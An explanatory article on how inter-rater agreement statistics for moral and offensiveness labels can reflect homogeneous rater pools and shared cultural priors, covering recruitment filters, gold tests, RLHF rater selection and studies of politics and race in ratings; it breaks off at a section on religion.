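# Homogeneous rater pools and shared cultural priors as a source of agreement on moral labels

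## What agreement between raters measures

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which people who judge the same items separately reach the same judgments. Statisticians have proposed measures of it for medicine and psychology for decades, and researchers who build datasets for computer models now rely on it as evidence that human labels are sound. Some of those labels are moral judgments, for example that a comment is offensive, that an act is wrong, that a chatbot's answer is harmful, or that a text expresses a value such as loyalty. Researchers use moral labels to train classifiers that detect such content and as the correct answers when they test language models, so faults in the labels affect both the classifiers and the test results.

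Raters, the people who assign labels, can agree on a moral label for different reasons. Two raters may both call a joke offensive because it would offend almost anyone, or because they share a religion and political views. The agreement statistic is the same in both cases.

### How a moral label is made

A dataset maker collects items, usually short texts, writes a question about them ("Is this comment offensive?") and has several raters answer it independently. The maker normally keeps the answer that most raters chose if the answers are categories, and takes the mean if they are scores. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), a collection of Chinese social media posts, keeps a moral tag if at least two of three raters gave it.

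*The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) contains 16,123 English comments from Reddit, each labelled by at least three trained raters. The categories came from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. A comment counts as expressing loyalty, for example, if at least half of its raters said it did, so with four raters a two-two tie is enough for a positive label.

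Majority voting can produce the same label whether raters were unanimous or split. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in their survey *Beyond Consensus*, connect majority voting with the assumption that each item has a single true answer. They find that assumption doubtful for tasks such as labeling toxicity, where a text may have several valid readings and the majority's can obscure a minority's. Some disagreement is still noise, however, and they cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which raters gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time.

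Noise explains only part of the disagreement between raters. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained raters had labelled for moral foundations, with three to eight raters per tweet. They trained one model to predict individual votes from the text alone and another to predict them from the text and the rater's identity. Adding the rater's identity raised the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed labels against false ones) from 62.6 to 72.8. Some of that gain may come from topic, since groups of raters saw different tweets, but it would be hard to explain if raters dissented only through carelessness. A vote depends in part on who casts it, so the label depends on the rater pool, the people from whom a dataset's raters are drawn.

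Dataset makers report agreement mostly because nobody can look up the right answer to "Is this comment offensive?", and agreement is the check that remains. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) write in *Cross-replication Reliability* that the concern is whether labels are reproducible or the product of individual quirks, and they note that respectable journals typically require an agreement figure. James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus* that high agreement is usually taken to suggest clear guidelines and repeatable results, while low agreement can point to vague instructions, too little training or a subjective task.

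### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters gave the same label. It is easy to understand, but it overstates the raters' consistency because some labels would match by chance. Two raters who chose between two labels by tossing a coin would agree on about half the items.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

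kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Take two imaginary raters, Anna and Ben, who each judge the same 100 comments.

| | Ben: offensive | Ben: not offensive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna: offensive** | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| **Anna: not offensive** | 6 | 50 | 56 |
| **Total** | 46 | 54 | 100 |

Anna and Ben agree on 40 + 50 = 90 of the 100 comments, so observed agreement is 0.90. Suppose each kept the same overall rate of "offensive" labels but assigned them at random. Both would then say "offensive" on 0.44 × 0.46 = 0.202 of the comments and "not offensive" on 0.56 × 0.54 = 0.302, so chance agreement is 0.505 (summed before rounding). Kappa is (0.90 − 0.505) ÷ (1 − 0.505), or 0.80, which means their agreement is four fifths of the way from chance to perfect.

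Kappa's correction for chance removes only the agreement expected from how often each rater uses each label. It doesn't remove agreement that comes from a norm the raters share about particular comments. If Anna and Ben attend the same church and both mark every blasphemous joke as offensive, kappa counts those matches in full as agreement.

Cohen's kappa handles two raters and a complete table. Real datasets have many raters, most of whom label only some of the items, and for these the common choice is Krippendorff's alpha, named after the content analyst Klaus Krippendorff. It works from disagreement:

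alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Anna and Ben disagree on 10 of 100 comments, a rate of 0.10. The expected rate is how often two labels drawn at random from all 200 of theirs, 90 "offensive" and 110 "not offensive", would differ: 2 × 90 × 110 ÷ (200 × 199) = 0.497. Alpha is 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.497, again 0.80. Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. When raters give scores instead of categories, the analyst can square the difference between two ratings, so that a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 1 against a 2.

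Alpha and Cohen's kappa are not quite mathematically equivalent for two raters with complete data, although James says they are. As Wong and colleagues explain, Cohen's formula allows each rater a separate rate for each label, whereas alpha treats the raters as interchangeable. When one rater is much stricter than the other, alpha tends to be lower than kappa.

### When one label is rare

Suppose Anna and Ben now judge 100 comments from a politer forum, where hardly anything is offensive. They disagree exactly as often as before, four times one way and six times the other.

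| | Ben: offensive | Ben: not offensive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna: offensive** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Anna: not offensive** | 6 | 88 | 94 |
| **Total** | 8 | 92 | 100 |

Observed agreement is still 0.90. Chance agreement has risen to 0.06 × 0.08 + 0.94 × 0.92 = 0.870, because two people who nearly always say "not offensive" will nearly always match. Kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.870) ÷ (1 − 0.870), about 0.23, and alpha to 0.24.

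Statisticians call this a paradox, but the low figure is informative. At least one of the two raters called 12 of these comments offensive, and both did so for only 2. On the ruder forum, at least one rater called 50 comments offensive, and both did so for 40. The raters agreed on 90 percent of all comments in both forums, so that percentage doesn't show the difference.

The same effect appears in real data. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, re-examined two veterinary eye specialists' verdicts on whether dogs were fit for breeding. The two agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because both passed almost every dog. When Kowalska and colleagues divided the agreed cases roughly equally between passes and failures, leaving the seven disagreements unchanged, kappa rose to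 0.77. *Measuring agreement among several raters*, which adapts kappa to cases where a rater may put one item in several categories, reports that the problem affects kappa-like measures in general.

Moral datasets are very prone to this effect because most text expresses no particular moral concern. In the Reddit corpus, the majority vote found purity in only 323 of the 16,123 comments, so a rater who never ticked "purity" would match the majority label 98% of the time. Trager and colleagues report that most of their kappas are low. They also report PABAK, a version of kappa adjusted for prevalence and bias, which shows medium to high agreement for the same votes. With two categories, however, PABAK is twice the observed agreement minus 1, so it adds no information to percent agreement. It is 0.80 for Anna and Ben on both forums. Kowalska and colleagues recommend using PABAK alongside kappa,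 not in place of it, which seems right for moral labels too.

Rarity also complicates comparisons between moral labels. Ren and colleagues found lower alphas for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness, and they take this as a sign that judgments about those three are more subjective. That may be true, but those three are also the rarest labels in the data (purity makes up 9% of the votes, care 20%), and rarity alone would lower alpha. Their prediction model is better evidence that judgments about authority and purity are more subjective. Information about the rater improved its predictions by about 19 or 20 points for those two labels, compared with 7 for fairness and 10 for care. The improvement for loyalty was 11 points, hardly different from care.

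### How much agreement is enough

Most researchers who describe a kappa value in words use the scale from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. On this scale, a value below 0 is poor, 0 to 0.20 is slight, 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. Many fields treat 0.6 as the minimum for publication.

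Landis and Koch introduced the bands to label agreement in a worked example. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, graded how likely patients were to have multiple sclerosis on a four-grade scale. They gave the same grade to 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients. Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that example. They did not argue that 0.6 separates good data from bad.

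Wong and colleagues argue that the scale is especially ill-suited to crowdsourced moral and emotional judgments. Pairs of graduate students with a detailed manual once did much of this labelling, but most of it is now done by crowd workers, who take small paid tasks online and vary widely in culture and training. The questions have also changed. Published reliabilities for the toxicity of online comments range from 0.2 to 0.4, and ambiguity may keep them there however careful the raters are. Dataset makers also no longer deliberately balance their datasets, so the skewed-label effect lowers the figures further.

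The data support them. In their own data on facial expressions, raters from the same pool in Mexico City, using the same platform, reached 0.60 for "love" and 0.12 for "awe", which would count as moderate and slight agreement on the scale. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of moral judgments about "canceling" (the public shunning of someone over an alleged offence), reports an alpha of 0.501 for the stance of a text and 0.222 for its acceptability. A reader could learn little from a single pass mark about whether the raters or the question caused the gap. Small samples make a score even harder to interpret. The veterinary kappa of 0.18 had a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.38, which spans three of the bands.

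Agreement is still worth measuring despite these problems. Wong and colleagues complain that several of the most cited datasets in machine learning were published without reliability figures, and that researchers have used weaker measures, such as raw percent agreement, instead. They would keep the reliability statistic and judge it against a second labelling of the same items. This comparison includes the agreement between raters from the two labellings, which they call cross-replication reliability.

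Their criticism applies mostly to hasty judgments of low kappa values. High values need at least as much care, because people seldom ask who the raters were when kappa is 0.8.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which similar raters, given the same items and instructions, would produce the same labels. Validity is the extent to which the labels measure what they are meant to measure. James, following earlier work in computational linguistics, states that agreement shows reliability but not validity. Raters can agree because the guidelines are oversimplified or biased, or because tight deadlines push them towards the same superficial answer.

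People can agree and still be wrong. Suppose five members of a household set their watches by a kitchen clock that runs ten minutes slow. If asked separately for the time, they will all give the same wrong answer. Asking a sixth member of the household would only add to the agreement, but asking a neighbour who uses a different clock might expose the error.

Moral labels have no independent standard to check them against, so their validity depends on two things that their makers have to state. The first is the intended value, which is what the label is supposed to measure. "Offensive" could mean that a comment breaks a platform's written rules, that it would offend most of the platform's users, or that it would offend the people it is about. The second is the target population, the people whose judgments the labels are meant to represent. Suppose that five young graduates from one city agree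 almost perfectly about a set of jokes on religion. With the same alpha, their labels might be excellent evidence of what young graduates in that city find offensive but poor evidence of what churchgoers do. If the makers never say whose judgment they want to measure, alpha can't show whether the labels are any good.

The Reddit corpus shows how ordinary practice can produce a pool of similar raters. Trager and colleagues trained 27 undergraduate research assistants for two months, then kept five as primary raters, partly for their agreement with the others and partly for their commitment. In a questionnaire, the group reported leaning liberal and coming from families with above-average incomes. The researchers warned that pursuing agreement can inflate it artificially, urged the raters not to set aside their own beliefs, and said they could not claim to represent the moral concerns of the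 world's populations. Their kappas measure how consistently a small, trained and rather similar group applied a manual, not how a conservative or poorer reader would have labelled the same comments.

Wong and colleagues and James both warn that a homogeneous group may agree strongly for reasons that do not carry over to anyone else. The warning does not establish how much background affects moral judgments, or for which labels, and the meaning of agreement among similar raters depends on both. If the effect is small, five similar raters are about as good as five different ones, and their agreement deserves the trust that dataset makers usually give it. With a large effect, part of the agreement reflects who the raters are rather than the comments they labeled.

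## How rater pools come to be alike

The five main raters of the Reddit corpus were alike partly because Trager and colleagues hired undergraduate assistants and then favoured those who agreed. Most large datasets recruit strangers online, but these raters can also end up alike. They must live in the right country, belong to a platform, choose the task, satisfy its entry rules and pass its quality checks, and each step can exclude some kinds of people more than others. Researchers have measured how some of these exclusions affect a pool's politics or religion, but have only assumed the effects of the rest.

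### Country and platform

Researchers usually restrict rater pools by country first. Many recruit on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small paid tasks, and admit only workers in the United States. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) asked about 600 such workers whether politicians' statements were true. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) had 1,301 of them rate how misleading news articles were. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) came closest to moral labelling in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, where they asked 109 workers which tweets were misogynistic hate speech.

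| | Politics | Age | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roitero and colleagues | 47% closer to the Democrats, 22.5% preferred to vote Republican | 46% aged 26 to 35 | 61% had a four-year degree |
| Resnick and colleagues | 47% liberal, 26% moderate, 27% conservative | 62% under 40 | 59% had a bachelor's degree or higher |
| Hettiachchi and colleagues | 36% left, 21% centre, 43% right | – | – |

Resnick and colleagues describe their raters as somewhat younger and more educated than the American population. Two of the three pools lean left, and the third, by far the smallest, leans slightly right. Because pools can differ in this way, a dataset maker who wants to know the politics of an MTurk sample has to ask the raters.

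The gap in religion may be larger. Lewis, Djupe and colleagues (2015), in *The (Non) Religion of Mechanical Turk Workers*, compared five MTurk samples with a group of students and with the 2012 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. They call religion the most glaring demographic difference on the platform, and their MTurk samples consistently leaned towards having no religion. A label such as "offensive" has to cover blasphemy and jokes about the clergy, so a shortage of religious raters could affect it more than a shortage of Republicans.

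Newer data on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research studies, look similar. In 2024 the researchers who run the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey questioned a nationally representative sample from the polling company Ipsos and a second sample from Prolific. According to *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, the Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex but was more educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI than the Ipsos sample. In the Prolific sample, 36% had no religion, compared with 22% in the Ipsos sample. The political gap was modest, with average ideology scores of 2.83 for Prolific and 3.14 for Ipsos, where lower numbers are more liberal.

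Age and sex matched because Prolific can reserve a fixed number of places for each group. Its "representative sample" option covers age, sex and ethnicity, but not religion. A dataset maker could buy that option, describe the raters as representative, and still have far too few religious people. Prolific now also advertises samples matched on political affiliation.

For *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, Stagnaro and colleagues (2026) gave the same survey to 13,053 people from nine sources, all of whom had volunteered to take surveys. Samples with demographic quotas were closer to the population in attitudes as well as demographics, though their members often answered less carefully. According to a summary on Fabio Giglietto's research site, all nine samples were further from the national benchmark for Republicans than for other respondents. A pool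 with the right share of Republicans can therefore still misrepresent Republicans' views.

Clifford, Jewell and Waggoner (2015) reached a more reassuring conclusion about MTurk. They compared a large MTurk sample with two national samples, one questioned online and one face to face, on the personality traits and values that go with being liberal or conservative. Conservatives differed from liberals in substantively the same ways in all three samples, with small differences in the size of the effects. The exception was that MTurk liberals held more typically liberal values than liberals in the national samples.

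The two findings are compatible. Clifford and colleagues asked whether the same values separate left from right on the platform as off it, while the nine-sample study compared average attitudes with a benchmark. A group can keep the usual connection between values and politics and still be more moderate, or more extreme, than its counterpart in the population. If Clifford and colleagues are right, a dataset maker can correct much of the imbalance in an MTurk pool by recruiting more conservatives, because the values of those available relate to their politics in the usual way. Levay, Freese and Druckman (2016) similarly found, in *The Demographic and Political Composition of Mechanical Turk Samples*, that the gap in political attitudes between MTurk workers and a national sample shrank considerably once they adjusted for easily measured characteristics.

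Giving more weight to the answers of under-represented people does not always recover differences between groups. The nine-sample survey included a well-known experiment that asks some people about spending on "welfare" and others about spending on "the poor". According to the summary, the wording changed answers on every platform, but differences by party, race and age in the size of that change appeared only in the more representative samples. Weighting restored the average effect but not these group differences. If moral ratings follow the same pattern, a study on a narrow platform could find that background hardly matters because the people who would have shown otherwise were missing.

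A platform's workers also change over time, so two labellings from the same platform a year apart may come from noticeably different pools. Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) cite research by Arechar and Rand which found that the new workers who joined MTurk in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, made samples less attentive but more diverse and closer to the American population. The next year, a TikTok video brought many young women to Prolific. The company admitted in *We recently went viral on TikTok* that until then it had not actively balanced the demographics of its samples, except where data quality required it.

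Restricting raters to one country also brings in that country's norms. Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed nine American MTurk workers while they labelled tweets. Several applied a broad view of free speech when judging hate speech, and one linked that view to American law. The same worker had learned from earlier tasks that true hate speech should call for violence, openly or by implication, or at least be a little more than politically incorrect. These interviews show one way that raters who have never met could reach the same answer, though nine are too few to show how common such views are.

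### Who takes the task

Workers on these platforms choose their own tasks, and many leave before finishing. In the study by Roitero and colleagues, just over half of the workers who began the task abandoned it. One of the nine workers interviewed by Hettiachchi and colleagues said he signed out of tasks that conflicted with his values. In hate speech tasks, this could remove both the people most upset by the material and the people who think the labeling is censorship. Either loss would make the remaining raters more alike. This is only a plausible guess, because neither study reports the moral views of the workers who left.

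Resnick and colleagues provide a partial test. They randomly assigned 5,298 workers to three versions of their task, and only a quarter of them ended up rating anything. In the hardest version, workers had to search for evidence before judging an article, and 28% qualified. In the easiest, they only had to open the article, and 41% qualified. Because assignment was random, a difference in politics between the two final pools would suggest that the extra difficulty had filtered on politics. Both pools had about 1.7 liberals for every conservative, but moderates fell from 28% of raters to 21%. The test is rough because they also capped the number of ratings each political group could give to an article, which affected who took part. Still, it gives no sign that a more demanding task drives out conservatives at a higher rate than liberals.

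A few raters then supply many of the ratings, so a headcount can make a pool look broader than it is. In each version of the task, the median rater judged 14 articles, but the average was between 40 and 50, and the busiest raters judged more than 350 of the 368. Because of the political quotas, conservatives and moderates, the smaller groups, also supplied more ratings per person on average than liberals did.

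The same experienced workers also take part in many studies. Pew Research Center cites a survey of 291 MTurk workers in which the median worker reported taking part in 300 academic studies, 20 of them in the past week. That survey dates from 2014 or before, and it measured experience, not values. Still, such frequent participation means that two datasets with different makers and items may not have independent raters.

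### Approval rates and language

People who post tasks on MTurk, called requesters, can restrict a task to workers with a good record. Hettiachchi and colleagues required more than 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%. The approval rate is the share of a worker's past submissions that requesters accepted, and requesters can refuse to pay for work they reject.

Such a rule selects careful people when a task has a clear right answer, but for moral judgments it may also select people who are good at guessing what the requester thinks. One interviewee told Hettiachchi and colleagues that "being subjective is a big no-no for me on MTurk", because some requesters refuse payment over subjective criteria. Another followed the task's definition of hate speech even when she disagreed with it. A third, who had built a good reputation on the platform, felt secure enough to use his own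 judgment.

Workers should set their own opinions aside if a label is meant to record breaches of a platform's policy, but not if it is meant to record what people find offensive. Approval rules probably encourage workers to set their opinions aside, but every worker in both parts of the study had passed the rule, so Hettiachchi and colleagues could not compare them with workers who hadn't.

Language requirements select for fluent raters, who are more likely to be well educated and to come from countries where the language is in use. An English test for Indian raters, for instance, would favour the well educated. Some such test is unavoidable, because a rater who doesn't understand an idiom can't judge whether it is an insult. Testing may also affect which moral outlooks are represented in the pool, but this is a supposition, and the effect probably varies a good deal from country to country.

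### Tests scored against the researchers' own answers

Many dataset makers include "gold" questions, whose answers they have already settled, and reject workers who get them wrong. Roitero and colleagues used one obviously true statement and one obviously false one, and required workers to rate the true one higher. Resnick and colleagues set a quiz on the instructions and another on political knowledge. The knowledge quiz may favour people who follow politics, but workers could pass both quizzes without holding any particular opinion.

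Checks of this kind seem fairly safe. Stagnaro and colleagues found that two attention checks early in a survey improved response quality without making the sample less representative. But failing a check doesn't always mean a worker was careless. In the study by Roitero and colleagues, 12% of workers failed when rating truth on a three-level scale, and 22% failed when using a slider from 0 to 100.

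A gold question about a moral matter is riskier, because the answer key is itself a moral judgment. Two of the researchers on the hate speech study made their key by labelling the tweets, and a third, an expert on discrimination and speech law, settled the conflicts. They cautioned that the key was not equivalent to ground truth. In the first phase, where each worker gave a yes-or-no answer on 15 tweets, left-leaning workers matched the key 70% of the time, right-leaning workers 63% and centrists 58%. People who scored higher on benevolent sexism, a protective but condescending attitude to women, also matched it less often.

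Hettiachchi and colleagues did not use the key to exclude anyone, but their figures allow a rough estimate of what would happen if a dataset maker admitted only workers who scored above 65%. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve with the reported average and spread, which is only roughly true, about 68% of the left-leaning workers would pass, along with 44% of the right-leaning and 24% of the centrists. The left-leaning share of the pool would rise from 36% to about 50%, without the dataset maker asking anyone about politics.

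Left-leaning workers marked fewer tweets as hate speech than right-leaning workers did, 29% against 42%, so they did not pass by being quicker to see misogyny. The test partly measured restraint in using the label. The researchers had labelled 50 of the 140 tweets as hateful, so a worker who marked none would have matched their labels about 64% of the time, more often than the average right-leaning worker did.

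Roitero and colleagues found a smaller gap on a more factual question. Liberal workers were better than conservative workers at telling true political statements from false ones, measured against professional fact-checkers' verdicts, though workers' party identification made no significant difference. It is reasonable to prefer the better scorers on that task, since a budget figure is right or wrong. With hate speech, left-leaning workers may have agreed more with the answer key because they understood the definition better or because they shared the researchers' view of it, and their scores can't distinguish the two explanations.

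### Removing raters who disagree

A dataset maker without an answer key can try to catch people who click at random by comparing each rater with the majority and dropping those who disagree too often. Trager and colleagues chose their main raters partly on agreement, and DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, excludes some raters as unreliable. The method works if random clickers disagree with the majority more often than honest dissenters do, which may not be true on moral items.

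In a hypothetical pool, ten raters judge 100 jokes, 20 of them about religion. Seven are secular and careful, and call all 20 religious jokes acceptable. Two are churchgoers, equally careful, who call all 20 offensive. The last is a secular rater who is bored and tosses a coin on 15 of the jokes. Otherwise, all ten give the same answers. The churchgoers match the majority on 80 jokes. The bored rater matches it on about 92 or 93, because about half of his coin tosses agree with it. If the dataset maker drops every rater who matches the majority on less than 85% of the jokes, the pool loses both churchgoers but keeps the bored rater.

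After the cut, agreement rises and the dataset looks better, but the maker has removed the only careful raters who objected to the religious jokes. The numbers are invented, and a pool with many random clickers would give a different result. But the same thing can happen to any group that is both small and consistent, which is a fair description of believers on most of these platforms.

A dataset maker can catch carelessness better by showing a rater the same joke twice and checking for the same answer, or by looking for raters who finish too fast to have read the jokes. The churchgoers would pass both checks, and the bored rater would probably fail the first.

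Instructions can have a similar effect without removing any raters. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju in which workers labeled statements on controversial topics as neutral or opinionated. Workers gave more consistent labels when asked to answer as they thought most other workers would. The extra agreement comes from raters reporting what they expect others to say instead of their own judgment, which makes sense only if the label is meant to record the majority's view.

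### The raters behind AI training

Companies that train chatbots also hire raters, and they combine several of these steps. The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI trained on people's rankings of its answers. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI.

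Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers and wrote responses to sensitive prompts. Ouyang and colleagues had labelled the same material themselves, and they set a soft minimum of about 75% agreement with their own answers. The part of the test on flagging sensitive text was a moral gold test of the kind described above. The researchers then trained the contractors and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

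Nineteen contractors answered an anonymous survey. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The pool was far more mixed in nationality than an American MTurk sample, but it was narrow in age and education. Roughly three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The published table doesn't cover politics or religion. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the group did not represent everyone the models would affect.

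The screening does not appear to have raised agreement. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, while a second group, hired from the same suppliers without the screening test, agreed on about 77%. Both groups were comparing answers on all kinds of subjects, so the gap is little evidence about moral labels in particular. It is still a reason not to assume that every filter makes raters more alike.

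The work has since moved towards specialists. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, had dismissed about 500 general annotators and planned to expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. Specialists are better at checking a medical answer or a proof. But choosing raters by profession also narrows the range of education in the pool, which matters if the same people judge whether an answer is offensive. The pool may also be narrower in politics or religion, depending on the professions, but a check of raters' degrees doesn't record either.

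### Raters who use a language model

Raters can also become alike after recruitment, if they pass the work to the same chatbot. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked 44 MTurk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that the workers had used a language model for 33 to 46% of the summaries, based on the workers' keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written summaries.

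A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, put the rate of model use at around 30% for a similar task. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to copy and paste cut that rate by about half. The summaries written with a model were good, but they were more alike than those written without one.

Neither experiment asked for moral labels. Writing a summary takes minutes and ticking "offensive" takes a second, so raters have less reason to use a chatbot for labeling. They have more reason when they must explain their verdict or compare two long answers, as they do in much AI training. If two raters paste the same comment into the same chatbot and copy its verdict, the dataset shows two raters agreeing, although neither judged the comment.

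## How politics, race and religion shift ratings of offensive language

Most of the evidence on whether conservative or religious raters label comments differently from others comes from US studies that compare raters' self-reported politics, race and religion with their ratings. Background makes some difference in all of these studies, but a trait that matters a great deal in one can make almost no difference in another, depending largely on which comments the raters saw.

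### Racist posts and African American English

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues ran two studies on MTurk. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, such as one whose writer disliked having Black doctors. Five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, and five contained swear words but no insult to any group. Raters scored how offensive and how racist each post was, then answered questions about their politics and beliefs. Sap and colleagues recruited for variety, and the final pool was 59% liberal, 29% conservative, 85% white and 13% Black.

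They measured "racist beliefs" by asking raters how much they agreed with statements like the claim that discrimination against minorities is no longer a problem in the country. Other questions covered free speech and whether hate speech harms the people it targets. The table gives the correlation between each trait and the ratings of the five anti-Black posts. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

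| Trait of the rater | Rated offensive | Rated racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Measured by squared correlations, racist beliefs account for between a quarter and a third of the variation in raters' average scores, and politics for 14 to 19%. These shares are large for a survey, partly because averaging ratings of five posts removes much of the random noise in a single rating.

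Raters' race mattered less than their beliefs. Black raters rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white raters rated them 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts. Race was only weakly correlated with racist beliefs (−0.19), so balancing a rater pool by race alone may leave most of the variation in beliefs unchanged.

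Before the study, three trained undergraduates checked candidate posts for swearing and for offence to minorities, and Sap and colleagues kept only posts on which all three agreed. Nobody could have predicted from this agreement that ratings in a wider pool would follow the raters' beliefs so closely. The students were not necessarily wrong, since both Black and white raters found the anti-Black posts quite offensive on average, and raters mostly differed over how offensive the posts were.

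The pattern reversed for African American English, although it was much weaker. Raters with more racist beliefs called these posts slightly more racist (0.09), and so did conservatives (0.08, just short of statistical significance). No trait predicted how offensive raters found these posts. Conservatives found the swearing more offensive (0.17), as did people who valued tradition and obedience (0.25).

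The second study, which was closer to ordinary dataset labeling, had 173 raters and 571 posts. Each post received six ratings, two from white conservatives, two from white liberals and two from Black raters. Raters with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower scores, with coefficients of −0.13 for offensiveness and −0.19 for racism. Politics was no longer significantly related to ratings of those posts, but it was for posts in African American English, which conservatives rated as more offensive (0.14) and more racist (0.21). Conservatives were especially likely to see racism in posts containing a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed. Sap and colleagues suggest that some raters treat any reference to race as racist.

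These coefficients come from a different kind of model, so they can't be compared directly with the correlations in the table. Still, several results that were clear in the first study were faint or absent in the second. The second study had fewer raters, measured each belief with a single question, and used posts that varied far more. Its model allowed for differences between raters but not between posts, which adds noise. The large correlations probably show how strongly ratings can depend on a rater's background under favourable conditions, when everyone rates the same few clear-cut posts. The effect of any one trait is likely to be harder to see on ordinary material.

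In the first study, liberals and white raters scored posts in African American English as significantly more racist than posts with swearing, while conservatives and Black raters did not. Sap and colleagues note that some makers of hate speech datasets have selected workers for liberal views. This selection may not prevent mistakes about the dialect.

### Strictness and direction

A severity difference occurs when one group scores everything higher or lower than another. If conservatives gave every post half a point less than liberals, the order of the posts would stay the same, and a dataset maker could correct the scores by adding half a point or lowering the cut-off for "offensive". Correction is harder when one group is more lenient about some posts and stricter about others.

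Imagine two pools that each label 50 racist jokes and 50 harmless posts in African American English.

| | Racist jokes called offensive | Dialect posts called offensive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First pool** | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| **Second pool** | 30 | 15 | 45 |

The two pools are equally strict overall, and the raters within each might agree well with one another. But a classifier trained on the second pool's labels would flag the dialect more often and the jokes less often than one trained on the first pool's. No change to the cut-off would turn one set of labels into the other.

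Opposite effects can also hide a disagreement between groups when ratings of different comments are combined. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, simulated two comments, one that mostly men found toxic and one that mostly women did. The gender split was obvious for each comment alone, but men's and women's ratings looked alike once the two comments were combined.

Political differences in ratings can reverse with the subject. Hettiachchi and colleagues found that right-leaning workers marked more misogynistic tweets as hate speech than left-leaning workers did, the reverse of what Sap and colleagues found for anti-Black posts. The gap widened in a second phase, when workers could choose among five kinds of hate speech or "not hate speech". Right-leaning workers marked 68% of tweets as some kind of hate speech, and left-leaning workers marked 45%. Workers with higher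 scores for benevolent sexism also marked more tweets, with correlations of 0.34 in the first phase and 0.50 in the second, perhaps because a protective attitude to women makes an insult to a woman seem worse. Racist beliefs went with lower ratings of racist posts, so prejudice can raise or lower ratings, depending on its content.

### Whose ratings Perspective matched in 2021

In October 2021, Sap and colleagues scored their 571 posts with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, and checked whose ratings the scores correlated with most. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and 0.17 with those of people low in them. For posts in African American English, the scores correlated more strongly with women's racism ratings than with men's, and more strongly with the ratings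 of people who were strict about correct English than with those of people who weren't.

The result for anti-Black posts is weak. The gap of 0.12 narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), and Sap and colleagues made 80 such comparisons, so some gaps would appear by chance. A correlation also measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, and both sets could be too low or too high. It therefore can't establish their conclusion that Perspective underestimated the toxicity of anti-Black posts much as raters with racist beliefs did. They describe the exercise as a pilot, and it applies to the tool as it stood in 2021.

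### Religion, sexuality and parenthood

In the largest study of this kind, which did not concentrate on race, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 American MTurk workers rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The study, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, had five workers rate each comment on a five-level scale, answering "How toxic do you personally find this comment?" Kumar and colleagues included many comments with middling Perspective scores because a trial had shown that people disagreed most about those. All five raters gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments.

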